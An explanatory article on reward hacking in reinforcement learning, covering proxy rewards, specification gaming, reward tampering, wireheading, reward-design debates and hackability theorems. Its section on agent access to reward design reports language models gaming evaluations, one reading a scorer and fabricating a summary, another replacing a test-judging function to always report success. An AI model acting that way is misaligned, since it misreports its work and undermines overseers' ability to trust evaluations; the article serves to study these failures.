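# How agents exploit simple and complex reward functions, and what changes when they can inspect their own design

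## How a reward can be earned without meeting the goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward. It isn't told which actions are right, but the learning procedure makes those that led to high reward more likely next time. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent can meet. Because rewards often arrive late (a chess program may get one only when the game ends), the agent is trained to maximize the total over a whole run rather than the next reward.

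A reward function is a rule or program that turns what an agent does into a score. Engineers usually write it before training starts. A person asked to clean an office has a lot of unstated knowledge about what offices are for, but an agent that starts from nothing has only the score. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the later training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Those models already have a lot of knowledge at that stage, and their score often comes from a suite of tests or a second model.

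Agents trained this way often find loopholes, which are ways to earn the reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Researchers disagree about whether a reward that takes many factors into account has more or fewer loopholes than a simple one. They also disagree about what happens when the agent can read or even change the mechanism that rewards it.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Most loopholes exist because engineers cannot compute the thing they want. No sensor measures whether an office is clean, so engineers choose something measurable that normally goes along with cleanliness, such as the number of visible messes. The score the program computes is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the score an outcome would get if someone judged it by what the engineers wanted.

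Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a gap between the two on purpose. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which hold dirt and one a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or put a rug over it. The proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor registers as free of dirt, and a rug satisfies the sensor as well as a clean floor does. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin. After 500 practice runs on the proxy alone, the agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy and zero on the true reward. This is a tiny world with one fixed layout, and a robot that never moved would already score 20, so the zero is the more telling figure. The gap also has an exact size here. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's count has gone into the bin, lies under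 a rug, or is still aboard the robot when time runs out. So:

$$\text{gain in proxy reward} = \text{true reward} + \text{units covered} + \text{units picked up but never delivered}$$

Real tasks seldom allow such tidy bookkeeping.

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about targets in monetary policy in 1975. In plain terms, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. In an ordinary office, the more the robot cleans, the more bleach it uses. If the designers reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain, because bleach use tracks cleaning only while nobody rewards it. Theorists have since identified several ways such a correlation can break.

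### Gaming, hacking, tampering and wireheading

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down instead of stacking it. This is a failure for somebody who wants stacked blocks, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that somebody testing learning algorithms could count it as a success, since the algorithm found a clever way to maximise its reward.

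A weaker learner might never have found the flip. Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely an agent or a training process searches for higher reward. A slightly wrong reward that is harmless under low pressure can become useless under high pressure.

Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the specification is a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand anecdotes from machine learning, treats the two terms as synonyms. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished model. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, uses the wider sense in its post *Recent Frontier Models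 Are Reward Hacking* (2025), although a finished model receives no reward for its test scores. METR's reason is that cheating on a test is evidence that cheating was rewarded during training.

Reward tampering means interfering with the inputs, code or stored result of the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that goes into it. If the function learns from human feedback, the agent can also influence the people who give it, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls feedback tampering. In the extreme case, wireheading, the agent sets its own reward signal directly. Everitt and colleagues mention a biological precedent, 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed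 a button for stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep.

Authors differ on whether tampering counts as reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues include it, and describe reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a reward function. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists specification gaming, tampering and wireheading as three of six kinds of reward hacking. A published rate of "reward hacking" therefore may or may not include tampering.

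Distinguishing gaming from wireheading helps in choosing a remedy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking but stresses that a better reward helps against gaming, whereas wireheading calls for a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Some cases fit both descriptions. Osei's robot games the count of dirty cells when it lays down a rug, but one could equally say that it corrupts the sensor's input.

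### CoastRunners

The best-known case of a gamed reward comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats, and most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark that tested learning algorithms on racing games.

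The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Its score was still about 20 percent above the human average, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

The learning algorithm did not malfunction. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, which rewards steps on the way to the goal. If so, the game's makers designed it for human players, who already know they are supposed to finish the race. METR adds that the agent could not have known it was exploiting anything, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects on the screen represented or how people meant the game to work.

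Dharna and colleagues consider the design of the course as well as the scoring. Giving points for items along a path is a sensible way to encourage an agent to follow it, unless the items reappear. The researchers think the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle endlessly if the designers had placed the targets a little differently or left out the lagoon. If so, nobody could have found the loophole by studying the reward function alone.

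### A mining robot

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to compare a simple and a complex reward for the same job. The owners of a mining robot want ore brought to the surface and a robot that still runs at the end of the shift.

The simple reward is 10 points for each tonne that crosses a scale at the exit. The complex reward also gives 10 points per tonne, but subtracts 1 point for each kilowatt-hour of energy used and 50 points for each damage event that the robot's sensor logs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates why engineers want such extra terms with the example of a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery. *SpaceMining RL Environment*, a simulated asteroid-mining task, uses a similar combination, scoring its robot on resources, energy, efficiency and survival time.

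The table gives averages per shift, which is why damage events come in fractions.

| Behaviour | Tonnes over the scale | Energy (kWh) | Damage events | Simple reward | Complex reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended mining | 20 | 60 | 0.4 | 200 | 120 |
| Hauling waste rock over the scale | 40 | 50 | 0.2 | 400 | 340 |
| Reckless mining | 30 | 90 | 3 | 300 | 60 |
| Reckless mining, damage sensor off | 30 | 90 | 3 (none logged) | 300 | 210 |
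| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the simple reward, reckless mining scores 300 and intended mining scores 200, so a robot that maximises the score wears itself out. Under the complex reward, reckless mining scores 60 and intended mining scores 120. The damage term causes this reversal. With the energy term alone, reckless mining would still score higher, by 210 to 140.

Hauling waste rock earns the most points under both rewards because the scale counts any load by weight, even though the owners get nothing for the 40 tonnes of waste. The extra terms widen its lead over intended mining from 200 points to 220, because hauling loose waste takes less energy and causes less damage than cutting ore. No penalty on energy or damage will fix this, so the owners would have to measure something else, such as the ore content of the load.

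The damage term also creates two new loopholes. One is switching off the damage sensor, which raises the reward for reckless mining from 60 points to 210, compared with 120 for intended mining. Under the simple reward, switching it off gained nothing. This is reward tampering because it falsifies an input to the reward calculation. Amodei and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess turns off its vision.

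The other new loophole appears if the owners, worried about damage, raise the penalty from 50 to 500. Intended mining then earns 200 − 60 − 200 = −60, so the robot does better by standing still all day, which earns zero. Waste rock still earns 250, and reckless mining with the sensor off still earns 210.

The damage term closes one loophole, leaves another open and creates two more. The number of loopholes doesn't determine which reward is better, because the robot needs only one. If the robot searches widely enough to discover the waste rock, it will haul waste rock under either reward. If it discovers neither the waste rock nor the sensor switch, it will wreck itself under the simple reward but, with the penalty at its original size, mine properly under the complex one. The value of the extra terms therefore depends on how strongly the robot optimises its reward. The figures are invented,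 so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

### Three meanings of "complex"

The mining robot's reward is complex because it has many terms, each of which rules something out, and designers can easily forget one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the Lego reward needed to check not only the height of the red block's bottom face, but also that its top face was above its bottom face and that it lined up with the blue block. Having many terms does not guarantee safety either. The goal of NetHack, a dungeon game, is to fetch an amulet from the depths and bring it back to the surface. Its score combines monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

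A reward can also be complex because one of its terms requires judgement. If the mine's owners replaced the scale with a model that estimates ore content from photographs, the formula might be as short as before, but the term would contain a whole neural network. Amodei and colleagues warn that a learned reward may be pathologically high for some of the enormous number of possible inputs, and an agent that searches for high reward is searching for those inputs. Human judges can be fooled too. Krakovna and Dharna both describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through one camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

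In other cases the reward is simple and the environment is complicated. Examples are CoastRunners and a set of combat tasks built on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. One kind of unit has shields that grow back. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents let those shields recover and then shot at them again instead of destroying the unit. Amodei and colleagues write that a viable hack becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex, just as bugs become more likely as a program grows.

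These three kinds of complexity often occur together, so people can easily blame a long reward formula for a problem with a camera or a lagoon.

### Three degrees of access to the design

An agent may learn about its reward only through trial and error. The CoastRunners agent, for example, was trained only by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the computation of reward as part of the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. Krakovna and colleagues object that this is true in a sealed simulation but not in the real world, where every reward function is on a computer or in a person's head, either of which the agent might be able to influence.

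With read access, the agent can see how the scorer computes the reward. The mining robot would no longer need to discover by chance that waste rock earns reward, because it could read in the program that only weight counts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recorded a real instance with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic. One of the model's tasks was to summarise an article, but the file for that task was empty. The instructions had mentioned that the check on its answers was loose. The model opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary.

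With write access, the agent can change how the reward comes about. The mining robot could raise its payment from 10 points per tonne to 10,000, or skip the mine and write a total into the record. METR describes o3, a language model from OpenAI, doing something close to this on a programming test. The model replaced the function that judged its solutions with one that always reported success, and then submitted a trivial program. (Eurisko, a program of around 1980 that could edit its own rules, is a much earlier case.)

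An agent can have read or write access without having both. A robot can shake a sensor cable loose without having read any code, and an agent may be able to read a file it has no permission to change. Designers can also try to withhold both kinds of access. Amodei and colleagues suggest training an agent so that it cannot understand how its reward is generated, which would make the reward harder to hack.

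### The views in dispute

One view is that designers should add terms until the reward covers everything they care about. The opposing view is that the reward should stay short enough to check, because each added term can be exploited or weighted wrongly. Amodei and colleagues expect hacking to become more severe as reward functions get more complicated, but they also suggest that a combination of several rewards may be harder to hack than a single one. A more pessimistic view is that any fixed reward, short or long, fails once the optimisation pressure is high enough.

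Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable agent will seize control of its reward if it understands how that reward is produced. Others answer that an agent can know exactly how to cheat and still have no motive to do so.

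## Two views on complexity: add terms to the reward, or keep it simple

Some designers want to add terms to the reward, and others want to keep it short. Each side can cite real failures and a theorem in support.

### What a reward leaves out

Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and earns nothing extra. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such disruption in advance may not be feasible.

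Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, formalize this worry as a theorem. In their model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so the robot can only reach states $s$ that satisfy a constraint $C(s) \le 0$. C also rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually requires less of another. The person can name only J < L of the attributes. The robot receives a proxy that depends on those J alone, and it keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can.

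If this process converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute, so it would not have finished optimising.

That alone need not be a disaster, since the gains might be worth the losses. The main theorem identifies when they are not. It requires the set

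$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

to be compact (closed and bounded) for every utility level u. Loosely, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each attribute brings less and less additional utility for the resources it uses up. It must also be possible for an omitted attribute to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any such proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to u or lower, and this is true however low u is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse: without compactness, some incomplete proxy exists that the robot can optimise fully without such a guaranteed loss.

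Suppose the owners of the mining robot also care about the stream below the mine. Under intended mining, the robot spends eight hours of its ten-hour shift cutting ore and the other two running its dirty water through a settling tank, which uses almost no energy. The complex reward covers tonnes, energy and damage, but not pollution. If the robot skips the tank and cuts ore for all ten hours, it brings up 25 tonnes instead of 20, uses 75 kilowatt-hours and averages 0.5 damage events. Its reward is 250 − 75 − 25 = 150, compared with 120 for intended mining, so it stops treating the water. If the owners count the pollution as a loss of 100 points a shift, each shift is worth 50 points to them.

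This loss depends on the theorem's conditions. Treating water and cutting ore must compete for the same hours. If the tank ran by itself, the robot would gain nothing by neglecting it. The damage must also be serious. If the worst the robot could do was cloud the water slightly, a loss of 20 points, the owners would be better off without the treatment, with 130 points instead of 120.

### Partial and complete coverage

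The theorem supports covering every attribute, but it doesn't guarantee that adding only some of the missing terms makes a reward safer. It holds for any J smaller than L, so it applies to a reward that covers 99 of 100 attributes as well as to one that covers a single attribute. If the owners add a pollution term, the robot can take the hours from something else they forgot, such as bolting up the tunnel roof.

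More terms can still help in particular cases, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example shows. The designers of an online content recommender value four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy contained only revenue and engagement quality, utility rose at first and then fell. With any pair of attributes in the proxy, utility eventually dropped below its starting level.

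In this example, if the proxy is the sum of the attributes it covers, a system that optimises one attribute finishes with a total utility of 10. Two attributes give 14.1, three give 17.3 and all four give 20. Each additional term helps because the neglected attributes stop at zero, since the budget counts squares and negative values would use it up too. In the theorem's general setting, lowering an attribute always frees resources, so the loss from a single omitted attribute can outweigh all the gains elsewhere. The safety of a nearly complete reward therefore depends on how bad the missing attribute can get.

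The model also assumes that the robot's proxy uses the true values of the attributes it covers. It therefore doesn't account for the waste-rock loophole, where the mining reward includes ore but the scale measures it wrongly. Even a reward with a term for everything the owners value would leave that loophole open.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can keep gaining utility by changing which attributes the proxy covers, choosing at each point those to which utility is most sensitive. The number of attributes need not grow, and they do not conclude that designers should write longer rewards. The result requires that the robot waste no resources, change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and not obstruct the updates.

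### Adding a term after each failure

Engineers usually start with a simple proxy, train an agent, look at what it does wrong, then add a term or change a weight. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) calls this trial-and-error reward design. The paper reviews 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. Eight of them explained how the reward was designed, and in all eight the researchers had followed some version of this procedure, starting with a weighted sum and adjusting it by hand until the agent drove satisfactorily.

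The procedure does catch some problems. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, perhaps because the designers had already noticed them and tuned them away. But a tuned reward may suit only the learning algorithm and length of training used during tuning. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer, which would put the reward under more optimisation pressure than it faced during tuning. It is also unclear whether designers can patch loopholes as fast as more capable agents find them.

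Knox and colleagues then tested the finished rewards by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The car that crashes scored higher under seven of the nine rewards for which they could estimate scores.

In most of these rewards, the car gains points continuously for speed or progress but loses points for a collision only once. CIRL, a driving system that Liang and colleagues published in 2018, uses a five-term reward that adds points for speed ten times a second and subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 kilometres an hour the car gains 600 points a second, so it makes up the penalty for hitting a pedestrian in a sixth of a second. A crash also ends the trip, so a safe drive still scores highest, at 36,000 points in Knox and colleagues' estimate, compared with 16,900 for crashing halfway and zero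 for staying parked. The weights therefore do the most harm when the car can't yet drive well, because it scores more by driving and crashing than by staying parked.

In a 2019 reward function by Min and colleagues, overtaking another vehicle adds half a point and a collision subtracts ten, so twenty overtakes offset one crash. Probably no one intended that trade-off. A weighted sum sets a trade-off between every pair of terms, including pairs the designer never thought to compare.

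The two remaining rewards do score parking above a crash, but even the stricter one gives a higher score to a car that drives and crashes about once per kilometre than to one that stays parked. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. These figures rest on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where road safety isn't the standard. Still, different assumptions would have to change the numbers enormously to make the rewards look sensible.

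Knox and colleagues say designers can start training with a small collision penalty and raise it to its proper size as the driving improves, so the small penalty is a temporary training aid and not part of the goal. This answers a possible defense of the low penalties, which is that a beginner given a severe penalty learns not to move at all, as the mining robot did when its owners raised the damage penalty to 500.

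Knox and colleagues also treat a missing term as a warning sign, so their audit does not simply favour short rewards. Their list of what a driving reward should reflect includes legality, fuel, wear, passenger experience and pollution. To set the weights, they suggest expressing every term in money. There is precedent for this, since government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A designer could then derive a collision penalty instead of adjusting it until the car drives acceptably.

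### Several measures of the same thing

Extra terms can also serve as a cross-check. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, which could be different physical implementations of the same function or different proxies for the same informal goal. Designers could take their average or minimum, for example.

The mining robot's owners might add a camera that estimates how much ore is in each load. With more invented numbers, in tonnes of ore per shift:

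| Load | Scale | Camera | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore | 20 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Waste rock | 40 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Waste rock dusted with ore | 40 | 36 | 38 | 36 |

If the reward is the average of the two readings, waste rock still scores highest, because the scale's error is large enough to make up for the camera's low reading. If the reward is the lower of the two readings, waste rock earns almost nothing, because the robot has to fool both instruments at once. But then one faulty instrument can ruin the score of a robot that delivers real ore. If a dirty lens makes the camera read zero, a full load of ore earns nothing.

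Dusted waste rock defeats both combinations because it scores well on the scale and the camera alike. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards in a correlated way. A third instrument helps only if it fails under different circumstances from the first two, so a second camera of the same make would add little.

### What each new term brings with it

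The argument for short rewards starts with the problems each new term can introduce. A new term needs a weight and a sensor or some other way to measure it. It can also interact with every existing term, so the number of possible pairwise interactions grows from three with three terms to 28 with eight. The mining robot's damage penalty added a sensor that the robot could get more reward by switching off, and a weight that could make standing still the best policy.

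Terms can also overlap. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both count damage to the car, so a designer who sets each weight separately may penalize that damage twice without noticing. Deleting the collision penalty would leave out injuries to people, and deleting the repair penalty would leave out ordinary wear.

Amodei and colleagues' comparison with software bugs supports short rewards less than it may seem to, because it is about the agent and its strategies, not the length of the reward. They also say that hacking "may become more severe with more complicated reward functions", but this is an expectation, not a result. They point out that when an agent sees only part of its environment, some reward based on its observations and actions is always equivalent to the true objective. This gives some support to both views,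 since such a reward exists but is often too complicated to use in practice.

A small added term can change what the agent does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which an agent can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or move on to the terminal goal that the designers care about. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward per step is low. If the proxy reward function gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal itself, the agent can average M/20 per step by staying there, which is more than it gets by moving on.

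Rewarding an agent for reaching a useful state confuses reward with value, which is the reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. A charged battery has value to a mining robot because it makes mining possible. If the owners reward the robot for every minute its battery is full, as well as for mining, it may collect the most reward by never leaving the charger.

### Rewards for progress

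Designers often reward the means to a goal on purpose. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it gets any feedback. Designers add shaping rewards for apparent progress so that the agent learns faster.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm used shaping to teach a simulated bicycle rider to reach a goal. The agent earned extra reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the way back.

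Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this. The designer first chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, with 1 meaning no discounting. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses that reward when it returns.

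Suppose the rider circles between points 100 metres and 90 metres from the goal. With Randløv and Alstrøm's kind of reward, at one point per metre, each lap earns 10 points. With a potential and no discounting, the rider gains 10 points on the way in and loses 10 on the way out, so a lap earns nothing. The same cancellation happens on any route. Adding up the extra reward over T steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

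because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On a closed loop the first and last states are the same, so without discounting the total is exactly zero. With discounting a small remainder is left over. But if the agent keeps going and the potential is bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Circling therefore has no advantage over any other behaviour, and the policies that were best without the extra reward remain the best with it. (For a task that ends, the designer can get the same result by setting the potential of the final state to zero.)

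Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. They trace several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not based on a potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* later showed that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with suitable initial estimates of how good each action is. The shaping therefore affects where the learner starts without changing its goal.

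The rule preserves the best policy of the original reward, so it helps only if that reward was right. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block was rewarded for stacking only through the height of the block's bottom face, so it had no reason to do more than raise that face. The same height measure would have been a harmless hint if the designers had added it, as a potential, to a reward for a finished stack. The rule doesn't cover the mining robot's penalties for energy and damage, because the owners added them to change which policy is best.

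The distinction between hints and outcomes also matters in the driving audit. Knox and colleagues judge that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping. The shaping terms included rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane and passing other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight stated which part of the reward was the hint and which was the goal.

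The seven rewards that scored a crash above staying parked all included shaping, and six of them had four or more terms. The two that passed had no shaping and only three terms each. This isn't a controlled comparison of long and short rewards on the same task, and a collision penalty that was too small directly explains most of the failures. Still, the pattern fits the textbook advice that Knox and colleagues repeat, to reward outcomes rather than the designer's idea of how to achieve them. If a reward for fuel economy and safety has the right weights, an agent may trade one for the other and still improve the overall result, whereas giving up safety to stay in the centre of the lane achieves no outcome that anybody wanted.

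### Short, checkable rewards for language models

The best-known recent case for a simple reward comes from training language models to reason. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes rule-based or "verifiable" rewards, which a program calculates by checking the output against fixed rules. For example, the program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests.

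DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such a reward to train R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first studying human-written solutions. The reward had two terms of equal weight:

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{accuracy}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy term compared a final maths answer with the known solution, or ran a program against test cases. The format term checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

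DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because its researchers had observed that such reward models are open to reward hacking during large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had described rule-based checks as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

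To make its later model R1 more helpful in general conversation, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on preferences between pairs of answers. In one training run, the score from this reward model kept rising while the language model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek concluded that longer training on this signal may lead to reward hacking. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

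This evidence concerns how a score is calculated more than how many terms it has. The preference reward had a single term that contained a large neural network, while the rule-based reward had two terms that anyone could read. But a short rule can still be complicated to implement. A reward for passing tests is only as good as the tests, and DeepSeek had to generate its own for thousands of programming problems. It had an older model write candidate tests, removed those that rejected correct solutions, and selected from the rest those that exposed wrong ones. A program can still be wrong in a way that no test covers, and an agent with write access to the tests can bypass them.

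Higher scores do not prove that a reward is sound. *Sailing by the Stars* mentions research in which random and incorrect rewards improved some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, much as correct ones did. In those cases at least, the improvement cannot have come from the reward's accuracy.

R1-Zero also failed in a way that supporters of longer rewards would expect. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and its reward had no term for either problem. For R1, DeepSeek added a term for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a separate test of this term on a smaller model, language consistency fell steadily during training without the term and held steady with it. Adding the term left maths performance about the same and made coding slightly worse. Readability resembles the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, and the small loss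 in coding suggests that it did compete with the rewarded skill.

The simple reward worked very well for what it measured, but DeepSeek still had to add a term for something the reward left out. That term was also easy to check, since a program can count words. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek found no rule as dependable as checking a maths answer. It relied on examples from human annotators for these tasks and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. It considers scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem.

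## The view that no fixed reward survives strong optimisation

The arguments for longer and for shorter rewards both assume that careful design can produce a reward that is safe to maximise. Some theorists doubt this. They think every practical reward differs somewhere from what the designers want, and that a strong enough search will find the difference however many terms the reward has.

### Hackable and unhackable proxies

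Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this doubt into a precise question: can a change of policy raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one? Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if the agent could follow some pair of policies, π and π′, for which

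$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If the first function is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from π to π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, meaning that a switch that increases the proxy reward never decreases the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The numbers in brackets below are the points for each room, in that order. The first four rows are theirs, and the last applies the same test to a new case.

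| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | Omitting the kitchen never reverses a comparison |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | The proxy prefers the attic alone (true reward 1) to the bedroom and kitchen (true reward 2) |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | The proxy prefers attic and bedroom (2.5) to the kitchen (3) |
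| [3, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | No | The attic is worth more than the other rooms together |

The single-room proxy in the last row is not hackable, but the one in the fourth row is, even though it covers every room. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a designer can safely leave out details if together they matter less than any one detail in the proxy.

### What changes when the agent can act at random

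In the table, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Many learning algorithms produce stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities. Allowing these policies makes even the apparently safe first row unsafe. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the proxy [1, 1, 0], by 0.6 to 0.5, but the second scores higher on the true reward, by 1.5 to 0.6.

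Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions. They prove that if the agent may follow any stochastic policy in such an environment, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score.

The proof depends on the fact that total reward is linear in visit counts. Let $F_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Then

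$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

Each policy is therefore a point in a space that has one coordinate for every pair of state and action, and each reward function is the direction in which the total reward rises fastest. If the proxy points due north and the true reward points slightly east of north, a step west and very slightly north raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. The set of all stochastic policies has room for a small step in any direction, because every probability can shift a little. A harmful step therefore exists unless the two directions coincide.

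The argument doesn't depend on how many terms the reward has, because a reward with one term and a reward with fifty both reduce to a list of numbers, one for each state and action. Extra terms may reduce the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and so leave fewer harmful steps, but the theorem doesn't measure that angle. The theorem also holds if the agent considers only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones.

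For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy need not be a copy of the true reward. One can construct such a proxy by slowly turning the direction of the true reward until two policies tie, and stopping before any pair swaps order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Skalse and colleagues' statement of this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, turning the direction until they tie makes the proxy trivial. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set, but the result offers designers little practical help because the construction starts from the true reward, which they were unable to write down.

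Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if the robot could in principle solve climate change and receive no reward for it, but this is not a practical concern. They suggest counting only reversals that lose more than a certain amount of true reward, or weighting each reversal by its probability during training. They also say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

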